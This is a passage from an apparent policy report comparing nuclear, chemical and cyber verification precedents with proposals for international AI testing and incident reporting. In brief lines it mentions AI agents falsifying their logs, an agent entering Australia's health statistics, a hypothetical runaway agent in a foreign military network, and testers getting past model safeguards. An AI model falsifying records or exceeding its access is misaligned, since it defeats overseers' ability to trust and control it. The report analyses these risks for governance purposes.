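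| Syria, 2011 | A probable undeclared reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | Held a closed meeting and took no action |
| Iran, 2026 | Unexplained uranium traces and refusal of access | Held a meeting in October; no new measures by early December |

Only Iran's first referral led directly to new sanctions. Romania and Libya were easy cases because their governments had already confessed. In North Korea's first case, the United States negotiated a separate deal in 1994 to freeze the plutonium programme, with little involvement from the Council. Findlay, who studied the cases up to 2015, concluded that none had followed the straightforward path in the Statute and all had been politically controversial.

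A referral can still be useful without sanctions, since it puts the inspectors' findings on record and makes governments take a public position. But a government has less to fear from a referral if it expects a friendly permanent member to veto sanctions.

### Iran's first referral

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, and inspectors later confirmed that Iran had hidden enrichment research for 18 years. The United States wanted to take the case to the Security Council in November 2003, but European governments disagreed, as PBS reported at the time. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, and did not want to lose that agreement.

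The agreement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed uranium conversion, an earlier stage in making fuel. According to Scoop's *U.S. Believes It Is Time To Report Iran to Security Council*, the American ambassador, Gregory Schulte, told the Board in September that its Statute required it to report Iran. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance. In the same resolution, quoted by the Arms Control Association, it also found that Iran's conduct had raised questions within the Council's competence, so it had grounds for both routes to the Council. It still waited until February 2006 to send the report, which left a few more months for talks.

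The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in July 2006. Between December 2006 and June 2010 it imposed four rounds of sanctions, each with the votes of all five permanent members. China and Russia had commercial ties with Iran but also wanted to keep it from getting a bomb, so the division of labour between the IAEA and the Council worked much as the agency's founders had intended.

Iran responded to the referral by ending the wider inspections it had accepted voluntarily, so inspectors had less access just as the Council was demanding more. It also kept enriching uranium, and increased its centrifuges from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2015. Sanctions probably helped bring Iran to serious negotiations, but the separate American and European measures against its oil and banks caused much of the economic damage. UN resolutions gave those measures a legal and political basis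 that Washington alone could not have provided.

### A veto turned around

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit enrichment and accept extensive monitoring. The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 and lifted its sanctions. The negotiators had to decide how the sanctions would return if Iran cheated, because Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution to reimpose them.

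Their solution, called snapback, reversed the effect of the veto. Any participant could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a veto, which would normally have protected Iran, could instead bring the sanctions back.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues write that Iran initially continued to comply, as IAEA reports confirmed, but gradually broke the limits as American pressure increased. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions off failed, with four votes in favour and nine against, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed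 by the same margin, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The British delegate later told the Council that six old resolutions had come back into force on 28 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

Snapback restored the sanctions, but applying them still requires cooperation. Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned lawfully. In March 2026 they tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee that oversees the sanctions. They lost the vote 11 to 2, Dawn reports, and had no veto because it was procedural. The committee still could not function (Kossaify 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend monitoring of the sanctions, although eleven members voted for it (Massoud 2026,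 *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

China had reasons beyond protecting Iran. In the General Assembly debate that followed, its delegate blamed the dispute on America's withdrawal from the 2015 deal, its "maximum pressure" campaign and two rounds of strikes during negotiations (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). The European Union's delegate replied that no country should prevent the Council from functioning properly. The practical lesson for AI agreements is that an automatic penalty also needs automatic funding and staff.

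### A finding, then an attack

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in, as Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* recounts.

Iran holds the agency partly responsible for the attack, but the timing doesn't prove that the finding caused it. Israel had been preparing for months, and a 60-day American deadline for negotiations had expired on the day of the vote. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said publicly that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The finding did give supporters of the attack an official document to cite, and a government considering whether to admit inspectors may care more about that than about what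 caused the bombing.

The attack made the agency's work much harder. According to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), the agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety. Iran then suspended cooperation and later allowed only limited visits to undamaged sites. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* reports that by June 2026 the agency could no longer give the size or location of the enriched uranium stockpile. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

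A new war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again. In June the Board demanded information and access but decided against a referral. On 9 September, fifteen months after its finding, it voted to report Iran by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and would politicise a technical matter. Wells Griffith, the American ambassador, said the referral showed that safeguards obligations were not optional.

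When the Council met on 27 October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto new sanctions. Three weeks later, the agency still had no access to the bombed sites. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant. The agency had never visited a newer enrichment plant near Isfahan and did not know exactly where it was, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

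Iran gives several reasons for refusing. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe inspections "materially impossible", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. In late November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, as The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports. Iran has also claimed that attackers could use the inspectors' information to choose targets. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial, argues that openness is the best protection against attack and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause suspending inspections until the agency makes a political statement. The editorial is right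 about the treaty, but Israel and the United States had bombed sites that inspectors were visiting regularly, so Iran has some reason to doubt that openness would protect it.

The damage has affected only part of the inspection system. Grossi told the Council that in the previous year inspectors had worked at more than 1,400 facilities and other sites, and the agency had reached conclusions about 179 states. Most governments evidently still think it worthwhile to admit the agency's inspectors.

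### Naming the attacker in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 ban on these weapons, has its own inspectors and can bring serious cases to the Security Council. Syria joined the ban in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. Russia and the United States negotiated a plan to remove Syria's declared stockpile, and the Council made it binding. In the same resolution, the Council decided to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria broke the rules.

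Reports of chemical attacks in Syria continued, most of them involving chlorine. OPCW fact-finders could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a joint UN and OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. Over two years it attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to the Islamic State group.

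The Council's agreement ended when the findings threatened Russia's ally, the Syrian government. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the first chemical attacks that investigators had attributed to the government. The joint investigation also examined a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. On 24 October Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, saying that members should read the report before voting. Two days later the report blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town and could not be sure who had handled the samples. It vetoed another extension on 16 November and a 30-day extension proposed by Japan the next day, and the investigation ended.

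Some of the Russian criticism had merit. The investigators had decided the town was too dangerous to visit, so they relied on samples, witnesses, videos and laboratory work. But Russia could have pressed for better methods without closing the investigation. Closing it left nobody with an international mandate to attribute the next attack.

In June 2018 Britain and its allies moved the task of identifying the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. At a special meeting in The Hague, members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff do this work. The 77% in favour exceeded the required two thirds of those voting. Russia said that the OPCW was taking over the Security Council's work. The new team issued its first report in 2020, attributing three attacks to the Syrian air force. A year later, OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the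 organisation, including its vote.

The OPCW could name a violator over a permanent member's objections, but it could do little to punish one. Syria lost its vote in the organization, but its government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The evidence survived, and the new authorities invited inspectors in. An AI agency with the same powers could at least put a violation on record, which a single Security Council veto was able to prevent in 2017.

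The OPCW also became a target. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with a car full of equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An AI agency that held model weights could expect similar attempts.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

The Council has also created its own inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, it required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, while a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest and reported directly to the Council.

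UNSCOM had far better access than an ordinary technical agency, because Iraq had lost a war and could not sell oil freely until it complied. Its inspectors could go anywhere at short notice and used an American U-2 spy plane. They supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. They found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, much more than its hospitals needed. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

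UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its staff and intelligence. Many inspectors were specialists on loan from governments that paid their salaries. When Iraq began moving documents and equipment ahead of inspections, UNSCOM started intercepting Iraqi radio traffic to find out how, and relied on foreign intelligence services to interpret the recordings. The security units that hid weapons documents also protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone who listened to them to learn about the concealment also learned about his security.

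In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the weapons inspections in Iraq to collect intelligence for itself. American officials acknowledged helping the inspectors but denied using them to undermine the Iraqi government. Iraq had complained of spying for years, often while obstructing legitimate inspections. The complaint turned out to have some basis, though Iraq's claims of full compliance were false.

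On 15 December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The inspectors left the next day, and American and British aircraft began four days of bombing while the Council was still discussing the report. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, which ended its inspections.

The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade information for it. Blix's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, alongside the IAEA's. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later without the Council's authorisation, and their own search later supported the agency's conclusion.

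Governments that want to use force don't necessarily wait for an agency's findings or heed them. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria before OPCW inspectors had reached the site of a suspected chemical attack. The IAEA reached opposite findings on Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025, and both countries were then attacked. An agency probably has less influence over a decision to attack than its supporters or critics assume, but it can still lose its access afterwards.

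### Could an AI agency refer a case?

If the United States and China agreed to join, an AI agency could copy the IAEA Board's majority vote so that no government could veto a finding about itself. The IAEA has never used this rule to refer a permanent member of the Security Council. The 2018 chemical weapons vote came closer to testing a permanent member, but it exposed only an ally of Russia.

Governments would also have to decide how much of the Council's response should be automatic. Goldschmidt wanted the Council to adopt in advance general resolutions that would apply to any state the IAEA found in non-compliance. Members might accept such a rule more easily before they know which of their allies it will affect. Findlay thinks the process should stay flexible because many cases are ambiguous and diplomacy may produce a better result than a fixed penalty.

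For AI, Findlay's caution seems justified while testing methods are immature. Uranium particles can remain on a wall for years, and several laboratories can check the same sample. But a developer can delete an AI system's logs, and agents can falsify them, as OpenAI's agents did. A fixed penalty makes more sense for something easy to verify, such as refusing to admit inspectors, than for a disputed judgement that an AI model is unsafe. Snapback could be a model for rules on third countries, but it worked because the permanent members had designed it to use against another country.

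Iran's complaint about targeting could apply to AI too. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rival states would threaten to disable each other's AI projects to deter any of them from seeking AI dominance. If governments adopted that strategy, an inspector's list of data centres, power supplies and security weaknesses would help an attacker. An agency could keep less of this information, or let inspectors examine it on site without taking copies. But outsiders would then find it harder to check the agency's conclusions if a government disputed them, as Iraq and Syria both did with unfavourable findings.

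## Can technical talks be kept apart from security rivalry?

Governments that dislike inspectors' findings often accuse the inspectors of having political motives. One suggested remedy is to let experts from rival countries settle the technical questions first and leave the bargaining to diplomats. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this twice in Geneva in 1958, a few months apart. The first conference produced a detailed plan for detecting nuclear tests. The second, on preventing surprise attack, never agreed on an agenda.

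### Listening for nuclear tests

In 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed, as they had over the Baruch Plan, about whether controls or a ban on nuclear weapons should come first. A halt to testing looked like a smaller step that both might accept. Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that President Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, dismissed this condition as a delaying tactic but accepted it in May 1958.

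Scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met from 1 July to 21 August. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence officers, the Soviet delegates spent the first two days seeking a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. When the Western side refused, the Soviets asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and then gave way.

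The experts then worked through detection methods, equipment and finally the whole network. Underground tests were the hardest part. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others, so a station that first records a pull has probably recorded an earthquake. But a weak signal hides that first movement. The experts agreed that at least five stations needed a clear reading for the network to recognise 90% of earthquakes.

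To do this for explosions as small as one kiloton, the West wanted about 650 stations and the Soviets proposed 100. The West then suggested designing for five kilotons. It calculated that this would require 160 to 170 land stations, while the Soviets calculated 130. The Soviets accepted the Western figure just before the conference ended. Between 15 and 20 stations would be on Soviet territory, each with at least 30 staff. The network would still leave 20 to 100 events a year of five kilotons or more unexplained, and both sides agreed that inspectors would have to visit the sites of these events.

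Politics still affected the talks. The Soviets resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive debris because aircraft can also spy. After several weeks, they agreed to flights by the host country's own planes with foreign observers on board. Scoville considered the flights, the stations and the inspections major political concessions. The technical agenda probably made these concessions easier, since a government can accept a scientific argument without seeming to lose a negotiation.

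### One explosion was not enough

Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, welcomed the finding that supervising a nuclear test ban was technically possible and proposed negotiations, which opened on 31 October. But the experts had relied on seismic records from a single underground explosion, and in October the United States carried out several more. Their signals were only about 60% as strong as expected. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that American seismologists concluded that what the experts had written about five-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to 20-kiloton ones.

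The American delegation presented the data in January 1959. For months Soviet diplomats refused to consider it, and when scientists from both sides finally met again that November, they disagreed about almost everything. One dispute was over how to convert the size of an explosion into seismic magnitude:

*American formula: M = 3.65 + log Y*

*Soviet formula: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y*

Here *M* is the magnitude and *Y* is the explosive yield in kilotons. The formulas differ little at 20 kilotons, giving 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so under the American formula, monitors would have to pick out a one-kiloton test from about 25,000 earthquakes a year. The Soviets put the number at 3,000. The Americans had used all the data, while the Soviet scientists had left out the smaller explosions and the readings from stations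 at certain distances, which they considered unreliable.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed sharply among themselves about whether to ban tests. The official records contain no sign that the Soviets doubted their own arguments, and the Americans had no instructions to emphasise disagreement. The evidence was limited enough that two interpretations were defensible, and each delegation preferred the one that suited its government.

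The diplomats also disagreed about other things, including whether foreigners should staff the stations, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva* reported in February 1959. In 1963 governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but let them continue underground. Nobody built the network, but *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) notes that, judging by later networks, it could probably have monitored the world down to magnitude 3 instead of 4, detecting signals a tenth as strong. Governments had therefore given up on a complete ban partly because of a weakness the network might not have had.

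### Watching for a surprise attack

The second conference opened on 10 November 1958, with five countries from each bloc. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, had already warned that it would differ from the first. In *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles*, written that July, he explained that watching from the air could give at most 30 minutes' warning of a long-range missile. Earlier warning would require watching for preparations, such as crews fuelling missiles, but these might mean only that the other side was on alert. A reliable warning might be possible only if governments first agreed to limit their weapons, because a breach of the limits would then be the warning. He concluded that nobody could separate the technical questions from the political ones.

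The American Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless wanted the delegation to discuss only inspection. Minshull (1958), in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, reports that military officers were privately saying they had heard before the July conference that the talks were only technical. After the experts succeeded, they said, public opinion and Soviet propaganda pushed the United States into committing to a test suspension with no inspection system in place. The success of the first conference had therefore made it harder to prepare for the second.

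The American delegates went to Geneva with narrow instructions. The Soviet Union sent a deputy foreign minister and several generals. The Soviet government had said in a diplomatic note that considering surprise attack was useless without steps towards disarmament (TASS, *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference*, 1958). The two sides argued about the agenda for more than five weeks and adjourned on 18 December without a date to resume, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*.

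The chief Soviet delegate accused the West of using the talks to gather military information. He had a point, since an internal American policy paper valued inspection inside the Soviet Union partly for its intelligence. But George Kistiakowsky, a chemist on the American delegation, told Eisenhower that inspection would also reveal the location, readiness and protection of American bombers and missiles, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. The department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials* records that William Foster, who led the delegation, reported a consensus that resuming the talks on the same narrow basis would be useless.

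The experts on nuclear tests could use instruments to help determine whether the ground had shaken and why, while those on surprise attack needed to know what a government intended. The Soviet Union also wanted a test ban badly enough to make concessions for it, and a seismograph reveals much less about a country's defences than an observer at a bomber base does. Timing may explain some of the difference, because Khrushchev provoked a new crisis over Berlin on the day the conference on surprise attack opened, but Killian had predicted the trouble four months earlier.

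### Twenty years of earthquakes

Seismologists kept meeting in Geneva, usually for a few days at a time. After a meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never lead to a working system. Sweden proposed a standing group, and on 22 July 1976 the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its early members came from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and neutral countries such as India and Egypt. The conference also invited non-member countries with useful seismic stations, including Norway and Australia.

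The Group had to specify a network of stations, a way to send their data, and centres to process it. It had no say in whether governments should ban tests. Members agreed on two levels of data. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only if someone asked about a particular event. This kept the traffic small enough for the telex lines that weather services used and let countries take part without handing over all their data.

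Console, one of the Italian members, describes three worldwide trials. The first, in 1984, used only the brief measurements. The Soviet Union formally proposed exchanging full recordings in August 1986, a year after Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests, and the second trial, in 1991, included these recordings. Up to four centres, in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and the Washington area, analysed the data. In all three trials the members practised mainly on natural earthquakes, which no government had any reason to hide.

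The Group had little diplomacy to contribute to. Talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped in 1980, and negotiations on a full ban began only in January 1994, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The scientists kept working under long mandates and leaders they chose themselves. Frode Ringdal of Norway was scientific secretary for the full twenty years, according to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research centre.

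When the treaty talks did begin, the negotiators' mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, required them to take the Group's work into account. They already had a tested design available. The Group's 1994 plan for its third trial had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, and the 1996 treaty provides for 50 and 120. The negotiators also used the seismic network as the model for the treaty's other three networks, which detect radioactive particles and sound waves in air and water.

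The end of the Cold War did much more than the Group to bring about the treaty, which has still not entered into force because several states whose ratification is required have not ratified it. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles. The network works anyway, and it recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

### Three places for cyber security

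Governments tried to separate technical cyber security issues from security rivalry by sending the two to different venues. In 1998 Russia raised cyber security in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which deals with how states treat each other. A small group of government experts first met in 2004 and could not agree on a report. A later group agreed in 2013 that international law applies online, and another produced eleven norms of responsible behaviour in 2015. The norms include not damaging other states' critical infrastructure and protecting the emergency teams that respond to attacks.

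The next group failed in 2017. In 2018 the Assembly voted for two rival processes, an American-backed expert group and a Russian-backed working group open to every state. Both reported successfully in 2021, and the open format survived. In July 2025 its members agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, and required it to hold its first organisational session by March 2026. It works by consensus, with a yearly plenary, smaller thematic groups and a review every five years. It has given governments a permanent place to talk, but no binding rules. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a September 2026 column in The Indian Express, pointed out that the norms were still voluntary after two decades and that attacks on critical infrastructure continued with impunity.

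The Assembly handled cybercrime separately. Russia pushed for a treaty over Western objections, and substantive negotiations began in 2022. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The treaty takes effect after 40 ratifications. It requires countries to outlaw acts such as hacking and online fraud and to share electronic evidence. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use it for surveillance.

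The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications networks, sets technical standards and helps countries improve their cyber defences. Its standard for digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine, works the same way in Russia and the United States. But when the agency revised its telecommunications treaty in Dubai in 2012, clauses on network security and spam divided the members. Only 89 of the 144 states entitled to sign did so at the conference. The United States and many allies refused, partly because they thought the text would help governments control the internet.

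Negotiating cybercrime and state behaviour in separate venues let governments finish a crime treaty while they were still arguing about how states should behave. This separation works poorly when an attack falls under both venues, such as when a criminal gang operates under a government's protection. Security rivalry also affects technical venues. The main international association of incident response teams suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

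### When has separation worked?

Separation has worked best when experts had a question they could answer by measurement and left governments to decide what to do about the answer. The Group of Scientific Experts, for example, could say how many stations a network needed without having to say whether anyone was cheating.

The shared data also has to be fairly harmless, like earthquake readings or a certificate standard, and unlike the readiness of a bomber force. Commercial secrets can cause as much difficulty as military ones. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the biological weapons ban because of concerns about proprietary information.

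Experts need time to work together before a decision depends on their figures. The Group had years to compare instruments and methods when little was at stake, whereas the scientists of 1959 were arguing over data that could determine whether a treaty was possible. Governments also have to want the work to continue. Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in August 2022 and six months later suspended its part in the treaty that provided for them, citing Western support for Ukraine. The inspections had worked for a decade, and both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits on warheads.

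### Testing AI models together

National AI institutes have worked much like the seismologists. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. A larger group of countries tested safeguards in ten languages in 2025, and a third exercise tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. The exercises were mainly meant to find out whether different laboratories could test the same thing and get comparable results.

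Any laboratory can examine a downloadable AI model without asking permission, much as any can study an earthquake. American and Chinese testers could work on the same model and compare their methods while revealing very little. But China has not joined the institutes' network, so the network's record shows only that friendly governments can cooperate. Testing can also serve the rivalry. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The US commerce secretary promptly used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI.

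Unreleased models are much harder to share, because they are valuable products and the findings from testing them would be useful to an attacker. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, although finding a universal method now takes hours instead of minutes. A developer needs to know exactly how the testers got around its safeguards, but few governments would want a rival to know before the developer had fixed the problem.

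The American and British institutes tested unreleased models together in late 2024, including OpenAI's o1. Events in September 2026 showed how much this cooperation depended on Washington. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on the 1st without giving the British institute early access, and the institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received it. Later that month, according to Politico's sources, cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked both companies to withhold their next models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not always prevented early British access, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

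*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the administration lifted the block in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on the 12th that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the reversal followed lobbying by Narayan, who also credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

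Britain is one of America's closest allies, yet its testers needed political help to regain access. China would be far less likely to see an unreleased American model, and American testers probably wouldn't see a Chinese one either. Rivals could still agree on how to run a test and each apply it to their own models. They should settle how to handle awkward data before they see any. If a score determined whether a company could release its model, testers might argue over which results to exclude, as the seismologists did in 1959.

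### Reporting AI incidents

Incident reports could follow the Group's two levels. Every country would routinely send a short notice giving the time, the type of system, what it did and whether it was still running. Countries would share fuller records, such as an agent's logs, only on request and only for serious cases. The body that collected the notices would describe events without assigning blame, and governments would draw their own conclusions.

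Some parts of a separate technical channel already exist. Since 2024 the UN's cyber process has kept a directory of technical and diplomatic contacts, which more than 100 states have joined. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the American government should have incident reports to share. The international registry described in that month's open letter from scientists and the planned US-China incident channel could use the same short form.

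Seismographs in neighbouring countries can detect a nuclear test that a government tries to hide, but an AI incident inside a company may leave no trace that an outsider could detect. Nobody would then know how many incidents had gone unreported. Governments would probably report failures that were already public or that threatened them all, and keep quiet about the rest.

The arrangement would be hardest to maintain if an AI agent entered another country's military network. The country that had lost control of the agent would have to share its logs to show that nobody had sent it, and those logs might reveal the country's methods of attack and defence. The victim would also want to know about intentions, as the delegates did in November 1958, and a technical report could only partly establish those.

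## Why do governments prefer different venues for AI?

Within three days in September 2026, the United States warned the Security Council against global governance of AI and agreed with China to share warnings about AI incidents. China wants the UN to be the main place for AI rules, but it is also setting up an AI organisation in Shanghai. These apparently inconsistent positions make sense when we consider what each government would gain or lose in each venue.

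### What governments gain from a venue

A government may prefer a venue where it has a veto or enough votes to win. It may want to control the agenda, as the host of a summit does, or to get technology and training from richer members. It may also want to avoid new rules, in which case a weak forum suits it best. In *Regime Shifting* (2004), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer noted that governments sometimes send an issue to a body that is unlikely to do much about it, which relieves the pressure to act elsewhere.

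Governments also consider what precedent they would set in each venue. In a study of trade complaints, Busch compares two from the 1990s. The United States challenged Canada's restrictions on foreign magazines at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a win could help it against similar policies in many other countries. Mexico challenged American duties on brooms under the North American trade agreement, where a ruling would set a precedent for only three countries. AI rules raise the same issue, since an American official who helps write a UN rule for Chinese models must expect other governments to apply it to American ones.

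Governments can also create a new venue. *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, describes how a coalition dissatisfied with an existing institution can take the issue to another existing body or set up a rival. Morse and Keohane call the second option competitive regime creation. In 2003, for example, the United States and its partners started the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction, instead of trying to change the law of the sea.

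These theories can explain almost any choice after the fact. They are more convincing when a government's chances of getting what it wants in a venue change and its preference changes too, as happened with drug patents.

### How drug patents moved between venues

In the early 1980s the main international body for patents was the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency in which developing countries had a majority. Its treaties let each country decide whether to grant patents on medicines, and dozens did not. American drug, software and film companies wanted stronger protection, and they persuaded the US government to raise the subject in trade talks. The United States could offer access to its market in exchange for stronger protection, and a country that broke the rules could face trade sanctions. The resulting WTO agreement of 1994, known as TRIPS, requires members to protect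 patents for at least 20 years, including those on medicines, though poorer countries got extra time.

By the late 1990s, patented AIDS drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient per year, far beyond what most African health services could pay. Developing countries and campaigners took the issue to the World Health Organization, whose members asked it in 1999 to help countries study how trade agreements affected access to medicines. In April 2001, the UN Commission on Human Rights supported access to drugs in pandemics by 52 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. Developing countries then took these statements back to the WTO. That November, all WTO members declared in Doha that governments should interpret TRIPS in a way that supports public health.

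The change of venue was only one reason they succeeded. A few weeks earlier, after the anthrax attacks in the United States, American officials had threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic, which made it awkward for them to oppose similar measures against AIDS.

The United States responded by changing venues again. It signed trade agreements with individual countries and small groups, including Chile, Singapore, Morocco and five Central American states, and many of these agreements protected drug companies more strongly than TRIPS did. Each partner negotiated without the large coalition it had in Geneva. Governments rarely used a 2003 WTO procedure that let them export cheap copies of patented drugs to countries that could not make their own. Canada sent one such drug to Rwanda in 2008.

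Developing countries could win statements in bodies where they had the votes, but those statements mattered most when the countries returned to a body with binding rules. They can win similar statements on AI in the UN General Assembly, but AI has no equivalent of the WTO to which they could then take them.

### The United States

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In the same speech, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements to manage. His main objection is apparently to international bodies managing them.

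That May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think the United States and China would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He planned to put in American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". This is a plan for international standards written mainly by the United States. The Assembly is a bad place to pursue it, since the United States has one vote there and lost the vote on the Panel's members by 117 to 2.

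The US government has worked on AI risks through smaller arrangements. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline.

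Most of the leading developers are American, so an accord between the US government and a few companies can cover much of advanced AI without giving any other government a vote. But the companies can back out, and foreign governments have no say in what the auditors check. Australia is not a party, even though an OpenAI agent entered its health statistics.

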